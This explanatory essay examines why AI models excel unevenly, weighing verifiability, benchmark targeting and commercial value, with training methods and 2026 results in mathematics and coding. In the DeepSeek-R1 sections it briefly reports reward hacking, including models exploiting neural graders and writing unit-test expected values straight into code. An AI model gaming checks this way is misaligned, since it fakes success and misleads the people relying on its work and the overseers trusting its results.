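# Verifiability, benchmark targeting and commercial priorities in shaping where AI models excel

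## What is uneven about AI ability, and how developers shape it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write programs, prove theorems, draft contracts and describe photographs. They do some of these tasks much better than others, and which ones they do best often has little to do with how hard people find them. A model's *capability profile* is the pattern of tasks it does well and badly. Researchers disagree about what determines this profile. Some argue that ability grows fastest where developers focus their training, which is on tasks a program can grade, well-known tests and work that customers pay for. Others argue that some tasks are simply harder than others for this kind of system, and that developers' efforts change the pattern less than they appear to.

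Two results from the second half of 2026 show how uneven AI ability is. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, by the mathematician Gowers (2026), describes one of them, the construction of the first non-sofic group, as among the most important open questions in group theory. Gowers had not expected to live to see another of the ten solved. In November, Google DeepMind researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which showed models a picture and asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front had no steam rising from them. Models from several companies failed to give the correct answer, which is four.

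The exam has 544 such prompts, in families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Their average falls to 85.8% when the scoring requires consistent success across repeated tries and across the variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). These results overstate how often models fail a randomly chosen easy question, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The top models reach 100% when allowed several tries, so they can mostly do these tasks, but not reliably. Across the exam, 73% of the wrong answers involve seeing rather than reasoning about text.

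This unevenness is usually called the *jagged frontier*, the irregular boundary between tasks a model can do and similar-looking tasks it cannot. The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that reports an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better on 18 ordinary tasks. But on a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's ability, 84% of those without GPT-4 got the right answer, compared with 71% of those with it and 60% of those who also had a guide to prompting it.

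### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, and at each stage they choose which tasks receive data, practice problems, computing power or staff. *Target selection* means all of these choices together.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Each prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, its internal numbers, that makes the correct token more likely. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this process with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a period. Each sentence lists the sixteen squares of a scrambled board, then the tiles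 to slide in order, then a period once the puzzle is solved. A model that predicts the next symbol well therefore also predicts the next good move. It will learn nothing about checkers, because no sentence in the language is about checkers.

A commercial developer, with much of the internet to draw on, likewise chooses what text to include, in what proportions, and how much computing to use on it. Some of the resulting unevenness is unplanned, because people write far more about some subjects than others, but developers also create some of it deliberately, for example by adding a large file of chess games. According to *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025), by 2024 the major labs were tuning their data mixes, generating synthetic text and adding material from chosen domains, often in a late phase that practitioners now call mid-training. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues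 text well but isn't yet much of an assistant.

Everything after that is *post-training*. It usually begins with imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good responses. The developer decides which tasks the examples cover and who writes them, and the cost of writing examples limits how many tasks they can cover. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They heard that imitation is the practical option when a good example is fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader isn't, which makes it one way to train models for work that no program can grade.

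Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then trains the first model using the predictions as scores. The developer picks the prompts, the judges and the instructions the judges follow. RLHF can improve tone, tact and helpfulness, which have no answer key. As Raschka points out, the bottleneck is again the price of human labels.

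The most recent of the four stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It replaces the predicted preference with a *verifier*, a program or procedure that automatically scores an answer, such as an answer key, a proof checker, or a unit test that runs code and compares its output with the correct one. A *verifiable task* is one that has a reliable verifier that takes few resources to run. The model attempts a task many times, the verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely.

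GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in January 2025, compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so training reinforces each success, which is 0.75 above the average, and discourages each failure, which is 0.25 below. (The original version also divides these differences by the spread of the scores.) If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

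For this stage the developer needs *training environments*, which combine a task with the tools to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. Choosing these environments and deciding how much computing to spend on each is the clearest form of target selection. At the end of 2025, Raschka described RLVR as confined mainly to mathematics and code. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported fast growth in environments for office work such as spreadsheets and expense reports. Sometimes a language model grades the attempts against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Labs also reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as text for models to imitate in other stages, so a choice made for one stage can shape another.

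### Three suspected influences, and difficulty

A task's verifiability may matter because automatic marking lets models practice on a scale that human graders could not support.

In *benchmark targeting*, developers choose data, training or reported results to raise a model's score on a particular benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Raschka made "benchmaxxing" the word of the year for 2025 and gave Meta's Llama 4 as a prominent example, a model that had excellent scores but disappointed the people who used it. The remaining possible cause is commercial value, which is what customers will pay to have a task done, and it influences AI ability through budgets. Benchmarks and customers affect a model indirectly, by giving developers a reason to train on one thing rather than another, whereas a verifier also changes how well the training works.

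All of these factors are distinct from *intrinsic difficulty*, which is how hard a task is for a given kind of model when effort and data are equal. No commercial developer spreads effort and data equally, so researchers have to infer intrinsic difficulty rather than read it off a score. How hard people find a task is a poor guide. People find counting mugs trivial because they have been looking at objects since infancy, whereas a language model is trained very differently. The consultants in the 2023 experiment were specialists working on familiar kinds of problem, yet many still relied on GPT-4 where it misled them. Gowers, writing only about mathematics, looked for a crisp description of the problems models are good at and said he didn't have one. Skill at finding counterexamples doesn't fully describe their strengths, because they also find proofs of difficult statements.

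Unevenness can also arise with no help from either difficulty or deliberate choice. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all tasks along a line and lets the correct answer wander randomly from one to the next, equally roughly everywhere, so that no stretch of the line is harder than another. The model knows the answers at points scattered at random and fills in between them. If *a* and *b* are neighboring known points, the expected squared error at a task *x* between them is

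(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap. Some gaps happen to be long, and the model does badly in the middle of them. More training data shrinks the gaps without evening them out. Doubling the density of points turns gaps of 2 and 8 into gaps of 1 and 4, which have the same ratio. Gans's work is theoretical and includes no measurements of real models, but it shows that a jagged profile alone is not evidence that developers chose its peaks or that the tasks in its valleys are hard.

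### Why the causes are hard to separate

The same tasks tend to be checkable, on a benchmark, lucrative and easy, so it is hard to tell which of these factors drove progress by looking at which tasks improved most.

Benchmarks need automatic scoring for much the same reason that RLVR does. Even Kelly and colleagues, who set out to collect embarrassing failures, left out image generation so that every answer could be graded objectively. Benchmark results therefore mostly cover tasks that can be checked. Benchmarks also become training material. For example, the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, some of them built on prominent benchmarks.

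Commercial value and verifiability also overlap. Code can be checked with tests, and companies pay a great deal for it. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected office workflows to boom because they are both. When a model improves at such work, either property could be the reason.

The effect of developers' choice of targets is hardest to separate from the effect of task difficulty, because of how reinforcement learning works. A model learns nothing from a task it never solves, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts produce at least one success about 73% of the time. At 0.1%, they do so about 6% of the time, and most of the computation is wasted. Developers therefore have a strong reason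 to choose tasks that the model already solves occasionally. They will then make fast progress on those tasks, and an outsider will see effort and improvement rise together, but developers put in the effort partly because the tasks were within reach. Customers create a similar feedback loop, since they pay soonest for what a model already does tolerably well.

One way through is to sort tasks by two questions: can a program check the result, and do developers aim at it?

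| | Developers aim at it | Developers mostly leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check it** | Short programming problems in Python | The same problems in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward programming language |
| **No cheap, reliable check** | Making slides from a written brief | Writing a comic sketch for a village pageant |

Results in the top left and bottom right cells are not very informative, because nearly every account predicts success in the first and weaker results in the second. (The pageant is only a plausible guess, since labs don't publish lists of what they ignore.) Results in the other two are the most informative, though those cells can look empty because developers seldom work on a checkable task that nobody wants and struggle to train on a valuable one that nobody can grade. Strong results on neglected but checkable tasks would mean that a model can do without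 targeted training there. Strong results on unchecked tasks that developers pursue, such as making slides, would mean that effort can make up for a missing verifier. A program can confirm that a slide file opens and has the right number of pages, but not that the slides would persuade a board, so even measuring progress requires a judge whom other people trust.

There is better data on tasks that are easy to check but that developers neglect. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and tested five models on them in mainstream languages and in five esoteric ones, which hobbyists know and businesses don't use. A solution counted only if its output matched exactly on six tests. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2% under any prompting method, and none solved anything beyond the easiest quarter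 of the problems. GitHub, the main public store of code, has 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. Sharma and Chopra argue that training on such languages would make no economic sense. At first sight, the results fit the developer-centered account, which predicts that ability will collapse where developers don't invest, even if the algorithms are identical and answers can be checked perfectly.

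But the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move a pointer along a strip of memory and change the numbers there, and people also find it miserable to write. These languages are both neglected and difficult, so comparing them with Python can't separate the effects of the two.

A follow-up study separates them a little. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra took four of the five languages and let models edit files, run drafts on an interpreter as often as they liked, and make three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, up from 11.2% at best in the earlier test. In Brainfuck, it did this largely by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, its Brainfuck score fell from 79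 problems out of 80 to 29. In Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, every model had scored zero in the first test. GPT-5.4 now solved every problem, and the ban made little difference.

The Whitespace failures therefore look mostly like unfamiliarity, which a model with good tools can overcome by trial and error. Brainfuck seems closer to being hard in itself, since GPT-5.4 still failed most problems when it had to write the code directly, even with an interpreter. Yet it solved nearly all of them by way of Python, a language that developers have trained on heavily. Weaker models with the same tools did not manage this. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 11.3% of problems across the four languages. Developers' investment in one task can thus improve results on a related task they have neglected, at least when the model is strong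 enough to use its skill at the first to do the second.

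## The view that automatic checking decides where models excel

Of the suspected influences on AI ability, verifiability has the most developed theory behind it. Its proponents accept that developers chase benchmarks and customers, but think verifiers matter more because they let a model practice a task millions of times without a person watching. On this view, ability improves quickly wherever such practice is possible and lags elsewhere.

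### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) begins by noting that checking an answer can take much less work than finding one. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a moment. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. People can also change this gap by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, which makes every later check easy.

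From this Wei derives *verifier's law*. How easily developers can train AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve everything that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei counts a task as more verifiable the more of these properties it has:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
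- The score follows the real quality of a solution closely, with little noise.
- The score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

The argument is that neural networks improve through very many small adjustments, so they learn fastest when each adjustment is based on a clear signal and the next can follow immediately. Wei thinks this is also why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

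As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wei also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. A fair test would check whether hard-to-verify tasks that received similar effort improved more slowly.

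Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, reaches much the same view from the history of computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether somebody could write down its exact procedure, as with bookkeeping or typing. Programmers now state an objective and use training to find a network that meets it, so the better question is whether a program can score the result. Karpathy requires an environment in which the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. The first condition isn't on Wei's list, and it rules out a good deal of ordinary work, such as sales, where a salesperson can't rerun the same meeting with the same customer.

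Karpathy says outright that verifiability is what drives the jagged frontier. Mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a right answer should progress rapidly, perhaps past the best experts, while creative and strategic work should lag, along with tasks that need context and common sense. Without a verifier, a developer has to rely on imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker, or hope that skills learned elsewhere will carry over. (Karpathy revised this account in 2026 to give more weight to what developers choose to train.)

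Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, applied the same idea to science and literature in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Douglas thought AI was more likely to do Nobel Prize-winning science than to write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel, because the scientific tasks have "more layers of verifiability". A chemist can check a calculation, then a synthesis, then a measurement before anyone knows whether the project matters, while a novelist can check much less before readers respond. Douglas added that people are poor judges of answers and are biased toward long ones.

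### How a model learns from checked answers

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of this kind of training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with verifiable rewards alone, skipping the usual imitation stage. They called the result R1-Zero.

1. The system drew 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each, 512 in all.
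2. A program scored every attempt. For mathematics it compared the final answer with an answer key and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming contests it ran the code against tests. A separate small rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nothing graded the reasoning itself.
3. For each question, the system compared the 16 scores with one another and gave every attempt an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
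4. The system adjusted the model's weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. One limit kept any single update from changing an attempt's probability too much, and a penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. GRPO, the algorithm, is named for the third step: the letters stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization. If *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, its advantage is

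*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts are right, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. These eight values sum to zero, as they do for any group. If only one of the eight attempts is right, it gets about +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a success more strongly when it is rarer in its group.

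Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving very hard and very easy questions more total influence on the weights. With the division, a question that the model solves once in eight tries has about 66% as much influence as one it solves four times in eight, compared with about 44% without the division. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to remove this bias, and Raschka lists that change among several that made training runs much more stable.

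The algorithm gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. If the model makes two mistakes that cancel out and so reaches the right number, the algorithm reinforces the mistakes too. This matters little for contest problems with a numerical answer, because lucky errors are uncommon and average out, but it would make the method unworkable for proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their 26,000 mathematics questions because it was too difficult to determine whether a proof was correct.

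### What DeepSeek's experiment showed

The main result was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. The model's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. No one had shown the model how to reason, but as training went on, its answers grew longer and it began to go back over its work and try other approaches.

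Contest problems from 2024 could have leaked into the pretraining text, so Guo and colleagues also tested the finished model, R1, on the 2025 contest, which took place after its training. R1 solved 75% of the problems. According to Raschka, turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 in computing, which is very little by industry standards.

DeepSeek built both R1-Zero and an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model. R1-Zero's post-training relied almost entirely on checked answers, while DeepSeek-V3's was more conventional. Comparing the two shows how training on checked answers affects what a model is good at.

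| Test | What scores it | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | Answer key | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Answer key | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces (contest programming) | Hidden tests | 1,134 (rating) | 1,444 (rating) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Unit tests | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing in several languages) | Unit tests | 49.6% | 12.2% |
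| IFEval (following exact instructions) | Rule-checking program | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | A language model's preference | 70.0% | 24.7% |

The top and bottom rows are what Wei and Karpathy would expect. A program can mark contest mathematics, where models improved enormously, but not the general requests, where they did much worse.

The pattern is less clear in the middle rows. Repairs to real software can in principle be checked automatically, but R1-Zero barely beat V3 at making them. Guo and colleagues attribute this to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because the tests took so long to run that they slowed down training. This supports Wei's more detailed version of the claim, in which the speed of the check also matters. R1-Zero did far worse than V3 at code editing and following exact instructions, although both tasks can be scored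 automatically. Some of that gap may reflect presentation rather than skill, since R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through.

The experiment also showed why noise matters. Guo and colleagues decided against using a neural network to grade reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training. This is *reward hacking*, or earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Programs are harder to exploit, but Douglas told Patel that models sometimes work out what a unit test checks and write the expected values straight into the code.

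### Why a model needs some early successes

A perfect verifier is no help if it only ever returns zeros, since a group with no successes teaches the model nothing. (The formula would divide zero by zero in that case, so programmers add a tiny constant that makes every advantage zero.) If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, a group of *G* tries contains at least one success with probability

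1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

With groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets something to learn from in about 57% of groups, compared with about 8% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time. DeepSeek's groups of 16 raise these figures to 81% and 15%, but doubling the number of attempts also doubles the computation needed. The base model averaged 15.6% on AIME. At that rate, a group of 16 includes a success about 93% of the time, although the average includes some questions that the model could almost never solve.

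*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a critical problem for hard questions and notes that DAPO, a popular successor to GRPO, handles it by filtering out questions that yield no successful attempts. This saves computing power, but it also means that training skips the hardest questions, even though the answer key is just as reliable for them.

A task's difficulty also affects whether a model can learn it. If two tasks have identical verifiers but a model can initially succeed, even occasionally, at only one of them, it will learn only that one. Douglas made this point in the same interview in which he stressed verifiability. A program that learns Go by playing against itself always has a signal to learn from, however badly it plays, because one side always wins, but a language model has to succeed at its task sometimes. Douglas thought that pretraining usually provides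 enough ability for this, at least on the tasks people care about.

It is only partly clear how much ability a model needs and what provides it. Guo and colleagues first tried their method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. They attribute the success of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining text, which let it produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then pick out. But size can't be the whole explanation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, reports that a base model with 7 billion weights reached 56.4% on the 2024 AIME through reinforcement learning alone.

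The details of training also matter. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several models that different groups had made by applying further reinforcement learning to a small model trained on R1's solutions. Most showed no significant gain over the small model, and only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. The earlier training on R1's solutions probably left less to gain, and one group had aimed for shorter answers rather than better ones, so its lack of progress is unsurprising. Still, all the groups worked in contest mathematics, where answers are very easy to check, and their results ranged from no significant gain to a clear improvement even though verifiability was roughly constant.

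Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training creates new ability or makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. On either view, the model needs some initial ability for the training to build on.

### Searching with a scorer

A verifier can also help a model after training. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, uses language models to propose computer programs. It runs each program, scores the result automatically, and gives the best programs back to the models as starting points for the next round. Wei calls it a clever version of guess-and-check and considers it perhaps the best public example of what easy verification makes possible. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side length 1.

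The hexagon problem has all five of Wei's properties, including a graded score, which avoids the problem of all failed attempts scoring zero. If eight proposed packings all fail to beat the record, the system can still compare the sizes of their outer hexagons and build on the most promising one. If the scorer reported only whether a packing had set a record, all eight would get the same score.

Wei suggests that a developer can turn pass-or-fail scoring into a graded score by averaging over many examples. This works for measuring a model's overall progress, but it doesn't help with a problem the model always fails, because the average score on that problem is still zero.

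AlphaEvolve also has an easier job than a training run in one respect, because it needs to solve only the problem it is given, and its method doesn't have to work on others. Wei compares this to overfitting, which is usually a fault in machine learning, and observes that nobody minds it when the one problem is unsolved and valuable. But AlphaEvolve does not change the weights of its language models. Its successes therefore show that verifiers are powerful tools for search. Verifier's law makes a somewhat different claim, about how easily developers can *train* a model.

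### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence for this view comes from 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published that December by a writer on the forum LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem of all. djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, which measures fame better than difficulty, but many people have usually tried and failed to solve the famous ones.

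People who hold this view could fairly say that they anticipated models' progress in mathematical research when others did not. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models had not really succeeded at problems requiring creativity. He contrasted research with contests, where a finite set of known techniques is enough. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* was describing significant autonomous contributions to research, such as one on the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. If creativity had been the barrier, models overcame it quickly in a field where an argument is either right or wrong.

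Open problems have no answer key, so a solution has to be checked some other way. The obvious candidate is a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used in this work. According to Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, acceptance by a proof assistant establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions behind it. A person must still check that the formal statement matches the one mathematicians had in mind. Apart from that, Lean is close to the ideal verifier because it is automatic, objective and very unlikely to accept an invalid proof.

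Some results did come directly from this kind of checking. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote proofs in Lean, which checked the attempts. The best system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler system that alternated between writing and checking solved the same Erdős problems, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. So by May 2026, formal checking was enough to drive discovery on a modest scale.

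On October 6, OpenAI released a larger wave of results, on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The other 58%, more than 200 results, were written mathematics without one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more Lean versions as it obtained them. So for many of the results, the written argument came first, and the formal proof was added later or was still to come. OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), which doesn't sound like a long search with Lean at every step.

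The Riemann hypothesis seems to have followed the same order. In *Math*, an early December headline on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI says that Alpöge and Claude posted a Lean proof that passed its check in under 48 hours. This was about two weeks after the date djbinder gives for the result itself.

Formal checking could still have played a large part earlier, during training. OpenAI published prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, and it may well have used Lean to train the model. It could also have trained the model on written proofs graded by another model. DeepSeek had already done something similar in late 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses a second language model to score explanations and reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition. It isn't clear from the public record which method mattered most.

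Some kind of check must have picked out the successes, since more than nine in ten of the problems OpenAI posed produced no result for release. The check was fairly accurate, even though not every result had a formal proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14, which is under 5% of the total, and Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Four days is a short time to find errors, so the final figure could be higher. The low rate so far still suggests that grading ordinary written proofs, which DeepSeek considered too unreliable to try in January 2025, had become workable.

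Lean was most valuable for the results readers had most reason to doubt. One 199-page paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Nobody could read the paper quickly, but the formal statement of its theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician can therefore confirm in minutes that it is the right theorem and let the computer check the proof.

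Formal checking was also becoming much easier over the same months, which complicates the argument. The mathematician Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that translating research papers into Lean went from possible to easy in about six months. Armstrong and collaborators formalized a classic theorem on the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of code. They also formalized one of Armstrong's own papers, which is 145 pages long, in about 36 hours. By comparison, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known project to verify a single difficult proof, took a team of volunteers from December 2020 to July 2022.

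Written proofs were hard to verify in 2025 and much easier to verify by late 2026, largely because AI had become good at mathematics. Verifiability and ability can therefore rise together even when ability comes first. Wei allows that tasks can become more checkable, but describes people doing the work that makes them so. When models do that work, their success at checkable tasks is weaker evidence that checking caused it.

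### What would count against the law

Evidence could refute some of the claims behind verifier's law, but others are true by definition. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires a verifier, so nobody can use it on a task that lacks one. Karpathy's requirement of an automatic reward is also true by definition, and would hold even if the method never worked on any task.

Wei's statement that AI will solve all solvable, easily verified tasks is nearly as hard to refute. It sets no deadline, so a task that AI hasn't solved yet doesn't count against it. The word "solvable" also allows a defender to exclude tasks that AI fails at. Guesses about the tosses of a fair coin can be checked quickly and in bulk, but no amount of training will improve them. Wei would presumably reply that predicting a fair coin isn't possible, which is a good answer for coins. For most tasks, however, nobody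 knows in advance what is possible, and anyone who infers it from the outcome makes the statement true by definition.

Elsewhere in the essay Wei is bolder, and predicts that solvable problems with all five properties will fall within the next few years. That could fail, provided somebody lists the problems beforehand. Lists of open problems in mathematics come close to what a fair test would need, because mathematicians wrote them down long before AI could attempt them, and on those lists the forecast has done well so far. (A proof is a slightly awkward case, since it lacks the graded score. If anything, that makes the success more impressive.)

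The claim that ease of training rises with verifiability can be tested, as long as people rate the tasks' verifiability before they see the results. Otherwise, any training failure can be blamed on a verifier that was too noisy or too slow. "Proportional" can't be meant literally, since neither quantity has a unit. There is some good evidence for the looser claim that the two rise together, including DeepSeek's trouble with slow software tests.

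The view also has exceptions that are hard to explain. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 mathematics contests held in 2024 and found it relatively strong in number theory and algebra and noticeably weaker in geometry and combinatorics. It's hard to see how differences in checking would account for that. A program can also instantly check a count of the steamless coffee mugs in a photograph against an answer key, yet models then at the frontier failed at this task. Developers may well have spent little effort on counting mugs, but if that is the reason, the view has to take effort into account as well as checking, and effort could turn out to explain much of where models excel.

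The remaining claim is that models fall behind on tasks without a verifier, which Karpathy needs to explain the jagged frontier. This claim is also empirical, and it depends on how well skills carry over from checked tasks and on whether substitutes for verifiers, such as rubrics, work. The last stage of R1's training offers slight evidence against it. In the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added rewards from a model that predicts preferences, for requests that had no verifier, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The benchmark's judge is also a language model, so some of that gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that language models rate highly. Guo and colleagues kept the stage short because longer training of this kind led to reward hacking, so they couldn't simply have scaled it up.

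The results on IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, are harder to explain on this view. A program can check whether an answer has the required number of words or avoids a forbidden one, so the task is about as verifiable as a task can be. DeepSeek's base model scored 58.6%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic lowered the score to 46.6%. Training the same base model to imitate a few thousand written examples of good conversational reasoning instead raised it to 71.7%. Instructions were equally easy to verify in both cases, and DeepSeek did not use a verifier for them in either.

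## The view that developers' choice of targets decides

On IFEval, what DeepSeek trained on mattered more than how easily a program could mark the test, and some researchers think this is usually true. They think a good verifier makes a task trainable, but each developer trains models on far fewer tasks than it could, and models excel at the tasks developers choose.

### Karpathy's revision

Karpathy had said in 2025 that verifiability drives the jagged frontier, but in April 2026 he gave much more weight to developers' priorities. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on April 10, he compared two OpenAI products. Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, "will fumble the dumbest questions", while Codex, a coding agent, can work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. He gave two reasons for the progress in coding. Unit tests provide a reward that a program can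 check, and coding is worth a lot to business customers, so the largest part of the team works on improving it, whereas voice mode looked "slightly orphaned".

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Karpathy was comparing an old model with a new one. Willison points out that voice mode runs on a much older model, whose self-reported knowledge cutoff is April 2024. The comparison shows what happens to a product when a company focuses on other products, but it can't explain why a single model does well at one task and badly at another.

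Ten days later, Karpathy gave a better example at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, a conference for founders and researchers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could refactor 100,000 lines of code, yet its advice to someone who wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away was to walk. Karpathy attributed such gaps to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", according to a transcript of the talk, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). Karpathy said there are probably many tasks that a program could check but that labs left out of training because the ability wouldn't be useful enough.

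Unlike the 2025 version, this one predicts that models should be weak now at checkable tasks that labs have ignored, and should improve quickly once somebody trains them on those tasks. Karpathy told the founders in the audience this, and advised them to look for such tasks and do the training themselves.

Karpathy gave a similar explanation for models' ugly code. The code works, but it is often bloated and full of copied passages, and repeated prompting didn't get a model to simplify Karpathy's small teaching program. Karpathy saw no fundamental obstacle and thought the labs just hadn't done the work. That may be right, but Karpathy also suggested that training has no reward for elegance, or no good one. If so, the lack of a verifier explains the ugly code at least as well as the labs' lack of interest does.

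A formula now circulates with the talk. It comes from Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a blog post whose text a language model wrote and Karpathy read over before posting. It reads, roughly:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

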